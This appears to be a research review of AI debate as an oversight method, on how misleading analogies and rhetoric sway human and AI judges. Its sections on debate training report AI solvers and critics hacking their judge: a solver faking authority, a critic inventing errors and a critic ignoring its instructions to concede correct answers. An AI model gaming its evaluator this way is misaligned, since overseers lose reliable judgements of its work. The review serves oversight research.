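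This example is easy to spot because the dishonest debater is plainly asking for a difficult calculation. Barnes and Christiano worried more about long arguments in ordinary language, where almost every step the judge checks is correct. They constructed such arguments for several physics questions and saw no easy way to tell them from honest arguments, which can also be long and complicated. Barnes later told Filan that their experiments had not firmly established that dishonest debaters can do this in general.

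Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since designed a form of debate that reduces the problem in theory. One debater breaks the main claim into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. The first debater then has to show that one of these estimates is wrong. A debater who has hidden a flaw so well that neither side can find it usually can't do this, and loses. The method can also reject correct arguments if small changes in the estimates would change the conclusion.

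A bad analogy could be obfuscated too. Someone might compare a proposed banking law with a reform from the 1930s and support the comparison with fifty claims about the history of banking. An honest economist could be sure that the comparison fails without knowing which of the fifty claims is wrong.

But most bad analogies are probably more like the ship. The honest debater can find the flaw and explain it in a sentence or two, but struggles to get the judge to give it enough weight. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports a related difficulty. When one AI system had produced a flawed solution, its critic had much more trouble learning to convince the judge of the right answer than learning to point out mistakes or exploit the judge's blind spots. So a rule that helps debaters locate flaws may do little against a vivid comparison whose flaw has already been pointed out.

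Even occasional errors by the judge could matter in training. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) constructs learning problems in which the best possible learner makes *d* mistakes if the judge is always right. If the judge gets *k* verdicts wrong, every learner makes at least some fixed multiple of *d* × *k* mistakes. These are worst cases and don't predict ordinary training, but they show that a judge who is rarely fooled can still produce a system that is wrong much more often than the judge is.

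### Knowledge that comes from many examples

Barnes and Christiano distinguished knowing something by reasoning step by step, as in a proof, from knowing it by noticing patterns in a large amount of data. Debate suits step-by-step reasoning better, because an opponent can question any step and the judge can look at that step alone.

Barnes gave Filan an example of the second. An experienced debater may know that a certain kind of physics problem usually comes out right if you think about energy and often goes wrong if you add up the forces. The debater has no argument for this beyond having solved many such problems, and the opponent can claim that experience favours forces. In theory the judge could settle the matter by going through all the problems each debater has solved, but that would take far too long, and an AI system may have kept the general lesson without remembering the examples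 it came from.

This may be a large part of what AI systems know and people don't. Lechner and colleagues argue that an AI system's advantage over people probably comes less from raw computation than from facts it has learned about the world that people haven't.

Analogies are also hardest to replace in this kind of case. In the ice cube example, the honest debater can drop the comparisons and argue from the principle about displaced water. Archaeologists who compare ancient artefacts with modern ones often have no such principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that analogy is sometimes the only justification available for a hypothesis.

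Suppose two debaters disagree about what an ancient tool was for, and each compares it with a modern tool. The honest debater may have studied thousands of tools and recognise the better match at once, but be unable to say which difference rules out the other comparison. The judge then gets no short, decisive reply, and has to decide how much to believe an answer just because a debater has found a comparison that fits it.

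### How much a well-chosen comparison is worth

A comparison that fits is weaker evidence when a debater has searched for it. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that debaters who make only accurate claims can still choose which ones to present, in what order, and how to frame them.

Some assumed numbers show how much this choice matters. A comparison *fits* an answer if it supports that answer and the judge finds nothing wrong with it. Suppose a comparison picked at random has a 0.3 chance of fitting the true answer and a 0.1 chance of fitting the false one. If a random comparison fits an answer, the evidence favours that answer by 3 to 1, and a judge who was 50% confident in it should become 75% confident.

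If the debater can search through *n* comparisons for one to present, the chance that at least one fits is 1 − 0.7<sup>*n*</sup> for the true answer and 1 − 0.9<sup>*n*</sup> for the false one.

| Comparisons searched | Finds a fit for the true answer | Finds a fit for the false answer | Strength of the evidence | Judge should move from 50% to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% | 3 to 1 | 75% |
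| 3 | 66% | 27% | 2.4 to 1 | 71% |
| 10 | 97% | 65% | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 30 | Over 99.9% | 96% | 1.04 to 1 | 51% |

After 30 tries, a debater will almost always have a comparison to offer, whichever answer it is defending. The judge sees the same convincing comparison as before but should hardly change their mind. (The calculation treats the tries as independent. An AI model's 30 suggestions may resemble one another, in which case they count as fewer.)

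A judge who ignores the debater's search will be far too confident. The judge in Kovařík and Carey's model ignores it, treating each argument as if nobody had selected it. Such a judge would multiply the odds by 3 for every comparison that fits, so three of them would raise even odds to 27 to 1, or 96%. But a debater who has searched 30 comparisons has a 59% chance of finding at least three that fit if the answer is false, and a 99.8% chance if it is true. Three fitting comparisons should therefore raise the judge's confidence only to about 63%.

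The same discount applies to the honest debater, who can search just as hard. If both debaters search 30 comparisons and each presents one that fits, the two comparisons cancel out and the judge should stay at 50%. If only one debater has a comparison that fits, the odds favour that debater by nearly 2,000 to 1. With these numbers, that would happen in only about 4% of debates, and the judge would have to notice that whatever the other debater offered instead didn't fit.

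Better checking changes the result more than most other things a judge could do. Suppose the judge works through the mapping and rejects nine in ten of the comparisons that seemed to fit the false answer, without rejecting any that fit the true one. The chance that a random comparison fits the false answer then drops from 0.1 to 0.01, and a dishonest debater who searches 30 comparisons has only a 26% chance of finding one that fits. A fitting comparison would favour its answer by 3.8 to 1, so the judge could reasonably raise their confidence in that answer from 50% to 79%.

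## What experiments with human judges have found

No published experiment appears to have shown judges the same debate with and without a misleading analogy and compared their verdicts. The closest experiment tested other persuasive techniques, including jargon and fallacies, on questions with known answers. Other experiments measured how often people picked the right answer after a debate. Debaters in those experiments could use analogies, but the published results don't separate the debates in which they did.

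### Rewriting one side of a debate

Liu and colleagues built their debates from four short detective stories. In one of them, a wealthy woman leaves a diamond necklace on her bed during a party, and it disappears. The culprit is Fiona Duncan, a guest whose pointed heels dent the carpet. The other suspect is Colonel Barrow, who is innocent but wears a baggy suit with large pockets. One AI debater accused Fiona and the other accused the colonel. The judges read the debate but not the story.

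Each debater gave three speeches, first retelling the facts that suited their side, then accusing their suspect, and finally answering the other side's accusation. Debaters could interpret the facts of the story but not add any.

The researchers then rewrote one debater's last two speeches to use a persuasive technique and left the other debater's speeches unchanged. They did this for both the debater who accused the culprit and the one who accused the innocent suspect, so they could tell whether a technique favoured the side that used it or the correct side. With the four original debates, this made 68 debates. The analysis covers 369 people recruited online, each of whom judged one debate and earned an extra 50 cents for choosing the right side.

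When the first speaker used a technique, 66.9% of judges chose the first speaker's side, compared with 49.7% when the second speaker used one. Half of that difference, 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), is the average shift towards the side with the technique.

| Technique | What the rewritten speeches did | Judges | Shift, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
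| Anchoring | Weighed everything against one fact from the opening | 74 | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacy | Used one kind of faulty reasoning repeatedly | 76 | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Described ordinary facts in legal or technical terms | 75 | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | Added a further reason and the facts behind it | 72 | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |

No single technique had a statistically significant effect, and the intervals overlap too much to rank the techniques. The figure for verbosity is also hard to interpret because the longer speeches contained extra evidence as well as extra words, and a sensible judge might well move towards the side that offers more evidence.

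Of the 72 people who judged the original, unrewritten debates, 70.8% chose the first speaker's side, slightly more than when that side used a technique. With so few judges, the true figure could easily be ten points lower, so this is weak evidence that the techniques helped only the second speaker.

Judges' overall accuracy works out at about 51% both with and without the techniques, because the techniques helped the right side as often as the wrong one. The published totals imply that judges were right roughly 60% of the time when the culprit's accuser used a technique and 43% when the innocent suspect's accuser did, a difference that average accuracy alone would have hidden.

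### Seven fallacies, but no false analogy

The fallacy debates used seven kinds of faulty reasoning, none of them false analogy: hasty generalisation, straw man, false dilemma, assuming that an earlier event caused a later one, judging a claim by its origin, moral equivalence, and begging the question.

Moral equivalence comes closest to a misleading argument from analogy. It treats a minor fault like a serious one because the two have something in common. The researchers gave the AI debaters the example of a lawyer who says that filing evidence late is no different from destroying it, since both keep the truth from the jury. The lawyer is arguing from analogy, with destroying evidence as the source and filing it late as the target, but ignores the critical disanalogy that the jury can still see late evidence.

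But the 76 people who judged fallacies were spread over 16 debates and up to seven fallacies, so we can't tell from their verdicts what effect moral equivalence had by itself. Moral equivalence is also used to make someone look guilty, whereas the ship argument predicts what water will do. A judge might be better at resisting one kind of argument than the other.

### Which debates the judges saw

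The researchers used only rewritten debates that passed a screening by six AI models, which judged each rewrite and the original version. A rewrite passed only if at least one model switched to the side using the technique and none switched the other way. If it failed, the researchers generated another version and tested that.

The 8.6-point shift is therefore the effect of rhetoric that had already worked on some AI judge. Untested jargon or repetition would probably have less effect. The screening used only AI verdicts, so it did not select versions that happened to work on these particular people. The estimate is fair for the debates in the study, but it doesn't apply to persuasive writing in general.

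The selected debates may be more relevant to designers of debate training than a random sample, since a debater rewarded for winning also keeps using arguments that work. Requiring an argument to persuade one model in six selects less strongly than long training does, so a trained debater might shift verdicts by more than 8.6 points.

The estimate could also be too high because the opponent's speeches were unchanged from the original debate. They rebutted the accusation but not the new way the accuser presented it, so nobody told the judges that a technical term added nothing or that a generalisation rested on a single incident. In a real debate, the honest debater can at least say that ice is not like a steel ship. Liu and colleagues show that rhetoric can influence judges when two sides are arguing, but they did not test whether it still does once an opponent has pointed it out.

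### Whether judges noticed

After giving their verdicts, the judges said whether they had noticed any biased arguing. Of those who had read a rewritten debate, 55% said yes, compared with 49% of those who had read an original one, which suggests that most people couldn't tell the difference. Only 30% correctly named the side that had used a technique, and 11% named the technique.

People who correctly identified the side using the rhetoric chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else who read a rewritten debate. Noticing the rhetoric may have protected them, but the researchers asked about it after the verdict, so people may have just described the side they had rejected as biased. The students in Holyoak and Simon's libel experiments similarly changed their opinions of the analogies to fit their decisions.

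Even if noticing did make judges more sceptical, it didn't make them more accurate. Those who spotted the side were right 52% of the time, and the others 51%. This is because distrusting a side for its rhetoric helps only if that side is wrong, and in this experiment it was right half the time. Similarly, a judge who learned to distrust every striking comparison would reject sound ones, like the cup of water, along with misleading ones, like the ship.

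Some judges were swayed by a vivid point over a stronger one. In the necklace story, several chose the colonel because of his large pockets, which are easy to picture but show only that he could have hidden a necklace. The marks from Fiona's heels are stronger because they are evidence of who was in the room. Of the 34 people who cited physical evidence such as the marks, 29 were right, compared with 4 of the 16 who gave other reasons. This doesn't prove that attending to physical evidence made people more accurate, because anyone who had already decided on Fiona would probably mention her heels. In another story, people who cited physical evidence were right slightly less often than the rest.

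### Whether the first speaker has an advantage

Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. Liu and colleagues treat this as an effect of speaking order. That would fit Barnes and Christiano's impression that honest debaters struggled most when the dishonest debater had gone first, and the finding that the crime metaphors influenced readers at the start of a report but not at the end.

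The experiment can't establish this, though. The culprit's accuser always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so differences between the stories could also explain the difference in accuracy. Among people who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% and 66% in the first pair of stories and 51% and 29% in the second.

The order of the debaters' statements, and not just the difficulty of the stories, may have affected the results. Thousands of readers had voted on the suspects on the website that published the original mysteries, and their votes suggest that each pair contained one fairly easy story and one where the culprit was less obvious. That makes an effect of order more plausible, but four stories are too few to be sure. A designer can avoid the problem by having debaters write their opening statements at the same time, or by showing each debate to different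 judges in both orders.

### How much an opponent helps

Other experiments have asked a more basic question: do people judge more accurately after hearing two opposing experts than after hearing one?

Michael and colleagues tested this with people in every role. Their 19 participants, most from New York University's debate team, argued about science-fiction stories of roughly 28,000 characters. The judge had not read the story and chose between two answers to a question about it. The debaters could quote up to 250 characters of the story per turn, and the software marked each genuine quotation. The judge could ask questions and decided when to end the debate.

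Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.04). They also needed fewer rounds in debates, 2.7 on average compared with 4.0 in consultancies. When a consultant argued for the wrong answer, judges believed it 40% of the time. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the researchers introduced consultancy about four months after the first debates, and the group of participants changed during the study.

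In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used stories from the same collection but had AI models do the arguing. People were right 60% of the time when they saw only the question and the two answers, 78% with a consultant and 88% with a debate. Judges who could ask questions during the debate were no more accurate than those who read a finished transcript.

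This experiment is relevant to the worry that debaters will search for persuasive comparisons. The debating model, GPT-4 Turbo, wrote 16 versions of its argument, and a second step kept the version most likely to persuade a judge. Judges were still right 88% of the time. But both debaters searched this way, and the judges were unusually well prepared. The researchers trained 30 people and kept the 21 who agreed most with one another and gave the best explanations.

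Judges in both experiments could also rely on verified quotations. Khan and colleagues warn that without them, a dishonest debater could invent an alternative story in which the wrong answer is correct.

### People who start with the wrong belief

Michael and colleagues ran debates about science-fiction stories that were unfamiliar to the judges, so the judges had few opinions about what happened in them. In 91% of the debates, the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. On many real questions, however, the judge already believes something that makes the wrong answer attractive.

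Carro and colleagues studied such questions on ten scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about. One question was about American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The correct answer was that the United States banned such flights and so restricted an existing market. The wrong answer was that it paid for exploratory research and then gave up because the idea wasn't viable. Someone who thinks nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft will probably prefer the wrong answer. In one debate, the dishonest debater exploited this belief by arguing that a country can't ban something that doesn't functionally exist.

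The study collected 507 human decisions. Each participant chose an answer, read a debate or took part in a consultancy with Claude Opus 4.5, and then chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people who answered the same question again after reading a debate (*p* = 0.028). Among the 80 in the consultancy group, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change.

The final figure of 57.6% is not impressive in itself. It represents 53 people out of 92, and guessing would produce a result at least that good fairly often. The better evidence is in who changed their minds:

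| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong at first, then right | 19 of 54 (35%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Right at first, then wrong | 4 of 38 (11%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

People in both groups changed their minds, but only debate moved them mostly towards the right answer. With consultancy, people were about as likely to be talked out of a right answer as a wrong one. Consultancy also raised average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, a larger rise than debate produced, without improving accuracy.

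Of the 45 people in the debate group who held a false belief about the general subject, 20% answered correctly before the debate and 44% afterwards, so most were still wrong. Judges could likewise find it hard to reject a false analogy that agrees with what they already believe.

The benefit may also be limited to the question debated. Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question about the same subject. They were right 58.4% of the time, close to the accuracy on the debated question but not significantly better than chance.

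In an earlier experiment, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues studied people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 and climate change, subjects on which opinions are usually firmer. According to Carro and colleagues, these participants' accuracy improved less than in the newer study, though it started higher. Each participant also judged more than one debate, so what they learned from one could have affected how they judged the next.

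### Several judges instead of one

Carro and colleagues also examined whether groups judge better than individuals. After the experiment, they formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate. With a simple majority vote, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by each person's stated confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both improvements were statistically significant.

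Most of this gain came from the debate, because the groups used the same voting method before and after it. Weighting votes by confidence produced only about two more correct decisions out of 72 than a simple majority did. It helped because confident people were more often right. Among people who had read a debate about the question they were asked, 61% were right overall, compared with 74% of those whose confidence was at least 75 out of 100.

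Khan and colleagues found an even stronger relationship between confidence and accuracy. Their judges were right 94% of the time when they were at least 75% confident. But in the detective debates, the most confident judges were right less than half the time. If a misleading comparison makes people sure of a wrong answer, giving more weight to confident votes would make the group's decision worse.

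Discussion among the judges did not help. In one part of the study, small groups of people talked for 3 to 10 minutes after reading a debate. Their accuracy had risen from 52.0% to 63.0% with the debate, and after the discussion it was 62.2%. Their confidence went on rising anyway. (The study also reports that judges who were right but outnumbered gave way more often than judges who were wrong but outnumbered. That happened in panels made up of copies of one AI model, and the difference was not statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of tests.)

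### Where the judges of debates went wrong

Michael and colleagues read every debate and consultancy in which the judge picked the wrong answer, and recorded the causes. Averages are little help in explaining these mistakes. The counts below are approximate because they are calculated from the published percentages, and a mistake could have several causes.

| Cause of the mistake | Debates (about 24 mistakes) | Consultancies (about 25 mistakes) |
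|---|---|---|
| Honest side failed to use important evidence | 46% (11) | 20% (5) |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 38% (9) | 20% (5) |
| Dishonest side played to the judge's false intuition | 29% (7) | 24% (6) |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% (6) | 8% (2) |
| Rhetoric and style persuaded the judge | 8% (2) | 8% (2) |
| Judge couldn't get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | Not applicable | 52% (13) |

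A false analogy like the ship argument would probably belong in the third row, since it gives the judge a misleading intuition. If the judge also overlooks the honest debater's reply about density, the mistake belongs in the second row as well.

The 29% of mistakes amounts to only about seven of the 154 debates, and the 8% to about two. These small numbers of successes are reassuring, but they don't show how often the tactics failed, because the researchers looked for causes only in debates that the judge got wrong. Seven successes in a hundred appeals to false intuitions would mean that judges usually resisted, while seven in ten would mean that they usually gave in.

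The table also suggests that opponents helped by supplying missing evidence. The most common problem in consultancy was that a dishonest expert withheld the evidence that would have settled the question. An opponent who has read the same story can quote it. Appeals to false intuition contributed to mistakes in about 5% of all debates and 6% of all consultancies. With so few cases, the true rates could be quite different, but there is no sign here that an opponent protects judges from these appeals as well as from missing evidence.

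### How debate can help while rhetoric still works

Debate made people more accurate in three experiments, but in another, rhetoric changed people's verdicts regardless of what was true. These results may seem to conflict.

| Study | Subject | Without a debate | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Science-fiction stories | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | Science-fiction stories | 60% | 78% | 88% |
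| Carro and colleagues | Little-known science and technology | 41% | 49% | 58% |
| Liu and colleagues | Detective stories | Not measured | Not tested | 51% |

The results are consistent because the experiments measured different things. The first three tested whether judges tend to choose the right side. Their debaters could be as eloquent as they liked, and where both were equally eloquent, the effects would largely cancel out. The detective experiment gave only one side an extra technique, so it could detect an influence that doesn't show up in the averages from the other three.

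In the detective debates, using a technique multiplied the odds that a judge would choose the side that used it by about 1.44. For a rough calculation, suppose the same multiplier applied to the debates in which judges were right 84% of the time, which is odds of 5.25 to 1. If only the dishonest debater used the technique, the odds would fall to about 3.6 to 1, and judges would be right 78% of the time. If only the honest debater used it, they would be right 88% of the time. Nobody has shown that the effect carries over, but if it did, judges would still be right in most debates, and each debater would gain by using the technique.

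Accuracy also varied between studies, from 51% to 88%, for several possible reasons. The most accurate judges had practised for weeks, while the others were online participants who each judged a single debate. Judges of the science-fiction debates could see which quotations were genuine, whereas judges of the detective debates couldn't check either side's account. No experiment varied these conditions one at a time, so we don't know which mattered most.

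Judge accuracy of 84% or 88% is probably too optimistic for a debate that depends on an analogy, because judges can't use verified quotations to tell whether melting ice behaves like a ship or a cup of water. Barnes and Christiano's early debates used physics problems of that kind and did not work reliably.

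## What AI debaters and AI judges learn when winning is rewarded

The people who argued in the physics debates chose their own tactics, but an AI debater learns its tactics partly through training. It argues a great many questions, and each verdict makes it slightly more likely to use the winning kind of argument again. People can't judge that many debates, so the judge is usually a weaker AI model. Whether the debater learns to use misleading comparisons therefore depends largely on whether that model accepts them.

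### Why training might favour the truth, and why it might not

If it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, better debaters should expose more of each other's mistakes, and judges should become more accurate as the debaters improve. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that judges did choose the right answer more often as AI debaters became more persuasive, but less often as a single consultant became more persuasive. However, Julian Michael points out in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, that the AI judge in that comparison believed the consultant about 90% of the time, which made consultancy look worse than it needed to.

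Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, repeated the comparison with a better-calibrated judge and debaters trained against copies of themselves. Debate was still the only method in which a stronger debater made the judge significantly more accurate.

Both experiments used questions about a text that the judge couldn't see, so a debater could improve by getting better at finding evidence in it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the text too. A debater who gets better at finding analogies doesn't give the judge any evidence from a hidden text.

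On the other hand, if a misleading comparison wins more often than a sound explanation, training will make it more common. How much this matters depends on whether debaters can choose which answer to defend. In the ice cube debate, a system that can choose its side can win by arguing, correctly, that the water level stays the same, while one that has to argue that the level falls can only look for a more persuasive comparison. Arnesen and colleagues made their debaters defend the wrong answer half the time.

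Competition between debaters may not be the best arrangement. Lechner and colleagues show that opposing debaters can do worse than cooperating ones in their mathematical model of learning.

### What happened when Google DeepMind trained debaters

For *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published in August 2026, a team at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition-style mathematics problems. The model acted both as the solver, which wrote a solution, and as the critic, which argued that the solution was wrong. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each exchange eight times. The solver's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic received the rest. The judge stayed the same throughout, and the team used the correct answers only to measure progress.

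In the one-sided version, the judge saw a solution and no criticism. The solver's reward kept rising, but after a while its accuracy fell. It had learned to rely on sounding authoritative and taking unjustified shortcuts. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, the judge could tell right solutions from wrong ones for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak. That peak was only slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6%. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%. The team considers the stability more important than the two extra points, because without an answer key nobody can tell when accuracy starts to fall and training should stop.

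The solver could choose its own answer, which seems to have mattered. When the team instructed it to give wrong answers, it learned during training to ignore the instruction, probably because solving the problem was the easier way to win.

The critic was rewarded only when the judge rejected the solution, even if the solution was right. In one version of the instructions, it was supposed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. Later it rarely conceded anything and instead quibbled over the wording of the problem. When the team weakened the judge, the critic began to invent errors, which easily fooled the judge. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable again, although the replies became more aggressive.

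A critic facing a correct solution is in much the same position as a debater who must argue that the water level falls. Designers could tell debaters not to use misleading analogies, but what happened to the critic's instructions suggests that debaters will eventually stop complying if such analogies help them win.

The team thinks debate training will probably lead players to hack the judge unless designers restrict them. In early runs without a word limit, the critic won on almost every problem by writing at length. A 150-word limit prevented this but would do little against the ship argument, which takes about 60 words.

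### Choosing whatever the judge likes best

Some of the same effects appear without any training. In 2026, Arcadia Alignment, a research group, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each of 28 problems, then calculated what would happen if a solver took several solutions to a problem and submitted the one that a weaker judge ranked highest. This resembles a debater's search for a persuasive analogy.

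On programming problems, choosing from more solutions raised the judge's approval and lowered accuracy. On a set of visual puzzles, it raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. So selecting for approval can either raise or lower accuracy, and it is hard to know in advance which.

Adding a critic reduced the harm on the programming problems. Selecting the most damaging criticisms as well made almost no difference, which suggests that an ordinary critic may be enough. But in the DeepMind team's preliminary runs, critics that didn't train alongside the solver helped no more than having no critic. The results may differ because choosing among ten or twenty solutions puts far less pressure on a critic than a full training run does. A fixed critic might be able to answer the ship argument but not a comparison that the debater learns later in training.

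The most a solver can gain by hacking the judge also depends on how hard the questions are. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) studies AI judges that have no answer key and shows that the gap between being convincing and being correct can't exceed 1 − accuracy. Persuasion can add at most five percentage points to the apparent success rate of a system that is right 95% of the time, but up to fifty if the system is right half the time. The danger is therefore greatest on hard questions, which are the ones debate is meant for.

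### Whether AI judges benefit from hearing both sides

Carro and colleagues got mixed results when they gave AI judges the same kind of debates about little-known science and technology that had made people more accurate.

| AI judge | Before the debate | After the debate | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
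| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Claude Sonnet 4's decline wasn't statistically significant, but Gemma, a small open model, fell to about the level of guessing.

Most of these judges already knew most of the answers, so the table is weak evidence about judges who start out ignorant. To study judges with false beliefs, Carro and colleagues told the models what to believe about each subject. After a debate, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% if its assigned belief was false and rose from 91.4% to 93.4% if it was true. Gemini 2.5 Pro overcame false beliefs more often, with its accuracy rising from 3.5% to 20.2%. A model told to hold a belief may not behave like one that actually holds it, but these results give little reason to expect an AI judge to drop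 a misleading view just because an opponent has argued against it.

### Judges that check and judges that summarise

How judges respond to objections may explain some of this variation. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, published in May 2026, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal paired five strong models with weaker judges on programming problems and visual puzzles. A solver proposed an answer. The critic, unlike DeepMind's, was free to agree or disagree with it, and was not trained to win.

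Three of the five judges scored 14 to 16 points higher with debate than with consultancy, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. The other two didn't improve. With a simpler prompt, one of the three that improved gained only 7 points. The improvement came mainly from the critic's first statement, and further rebuttals added nothing.

The three successful pairings, unlike the other two, had both a critic that was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and a judge that checked what the critic said. When these three judges reached a correct verdict after a debate, they had worked through the problem themselves at least 91% of the time. One of the other two judges did so in 82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy but only 31% after a debate, because it had started to report what each side said instead of finding out who was right. *Debate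 Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* treats this explanation as a hypothesis because there were only five pairings.

In the ice cube debate, a judge of the second kind might write that one side compares the cube to a ship and the other side disputes the comparison. A judge of the first kind would ask what the water does when a wooden boat floods.

The visual puzzles come closest to a debate about analogies. Each puzzle shows how some grids of coloured squares change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Judges who made mistakes had mostly adopted the solver's way of seeing the pattern. A good critic helped by suggesting another rule or pointing to a grid that the solver's rule didn't fit, much as the wooden boat exposes the mistake about air. But the judge could test a rule against the grids, and judges can rarely do anything similar in a debate about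 a proposed law or a research plan.

### Plausible explanations and emotional appeals

A plausible explanation can mislead an AI judge without appealing to emotion. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) examined models that judge answers to questions about images. When the image, question and answer stayed the same, an ordinary plausible explanation shifted the models' verdicts about as much, on average, as a deliberate attempt to persuade them.

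Obvious emotional appeals can even backfire. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 models act as jurors in American criminal cases and collected 432,000 decisions. Emotional statements by defendants could lead to harsher verdicts, because the simulated jurors sometimes took them as signs of guilt or inconsistency. A debater trained against judges like these might well learn to offer calm, reasonable-sounding comparisons. A filter for emotive language wouldn't catch the ship argument, because it contains none.

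### Surface likeness and shared structure

An AI judge has to look beyond word associations to reject a bad analogy. Ships and floating ice are both associated with water and sinking, but neither association explains why the water level changes.

AI models often score highly on short analogy problems of the form "A is to B as C is to what?". But *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) reports serious weaknesses when the problems include distracting alternatives. It also describes research from 2023 in which models did about as well as children aged 7 to 12, largely by choosing a word closely associated with C instead of working out how A relates to B. Those models are several generations old, so the finding is weak evidence about current judges.

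*The Curious Case of Analogies* (2025) examined the internal workings of models as they solved analogy problems. The models represented the relation between two concepts, but applying it to a new pair was often as hard as representing it. A judge with this weakness might correctly identify that a sunken ship lowers the water level because steel is dense, but fail to check whether the same is true of melted ice.

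Longer examples are more like debates. *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models* (2025) uses 18 problems, each with a source story, a true analogy and a false one. But a judge that solved all 18 could still be misled by the ship argument, because that argument's structure is fairly good.

### When there is no answer to check

Developers can automatically check a numerical answer, a formal proof or a program that comes with tests. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* credits such checks with much of AI's recent progress. Developers can't use them to judge a summary of a long document, a plan for an experiment or a decision about how to weigh one value against another. Even code can be only partly checked this way. The DeepMind team points out in a summary of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that code should be maintainable as well as pass its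 tests.

Analogies are likely to matter more where such checks are missing. A judge who hears a misleading comparison about a mathematics problem can still do the calculation. But much of the evidence about whether a research project will succeed may be how similar projects turned out, and the debaters will argue about which projects count as similar. Researchers also lose their means of detecting hacking. The DeepMind team needed the correct answers to notice that the solver's accuracy was falling while its reward rose. Without them, a debater that was learning to make more effective misleading analogies would seem to be improving.

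Expert opinion can substitute for an answer key. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers to score proposals for AI safety research, discuss their disagreements in pairs and then revise their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers expressed a clear and confident preference. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with 77% of these preferences. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60%.

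Guessing on 92 pairs would usually give a score between 40% and 60%, so even the best model was barely distinguishable from chance. Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. Greater general ability evidently hasn't made models reliable at this kind of judgement. However, the models saw the proposals without a debate, and opposing arguments might have helped them.

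Another substitute is a set of formal rules for argument. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, ran 192 debates about British government policy between 13 students and nine AI set-ups. A debater lost by conceding the opponent's original claim or withdrawing its own. Separately, more than 3,000 people read excerpts and said which debater was more persuasive.

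Readers ranked all nine AI set-ups above every student. Under the formal rules, a student came first and students took five of the top ten places. A version of GPT-4o that could look up political arguments and choose the most persuasive of several candidate sentences ranked first with readers but thirteenth under the rules. Plain GPT-4o ranked third with readers and fourth under the rules. A debater that searches for the most appealing analogy could also rank much higher with readers than under the rules. But each AI debater in effect decided for itself whether it had conceded, so some of the low rankings may reflect a readiness to concede rather than weaker arguments.

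## Debate rules that make an analogy checkable

Training rewards debaters for persuading the judge, but the designer decides which moves they may make and which questions they must answer. Six kinds of rules are relevant to analogies. Researchers have used some of them in debates with human judges, but nobody appears to have tested whether they prevent misleading analogies.

| Rule | Use in debates with human judges |
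|---|---|
| Ban analogies, or limit them to explanation | None known |
| Require a written mapping and a general claim | None known for analogies; Carro and colleagues made each debater keep to one general position |
| Cross-examine an earlier copy of the debater | Physics debates, with workarounds because nobody can copy a person |
| Allow a meta-debate on whether true statements support the answer | Part of the later rules for the physics debates |
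| Have both debaters write their openings at the same time | Physics debates, Michael and colleagues, Carro and colleagues |
| Reserve space for a reply to an analogy | Ordinary rebuttal turns only |

### Whether to allow analogies at all

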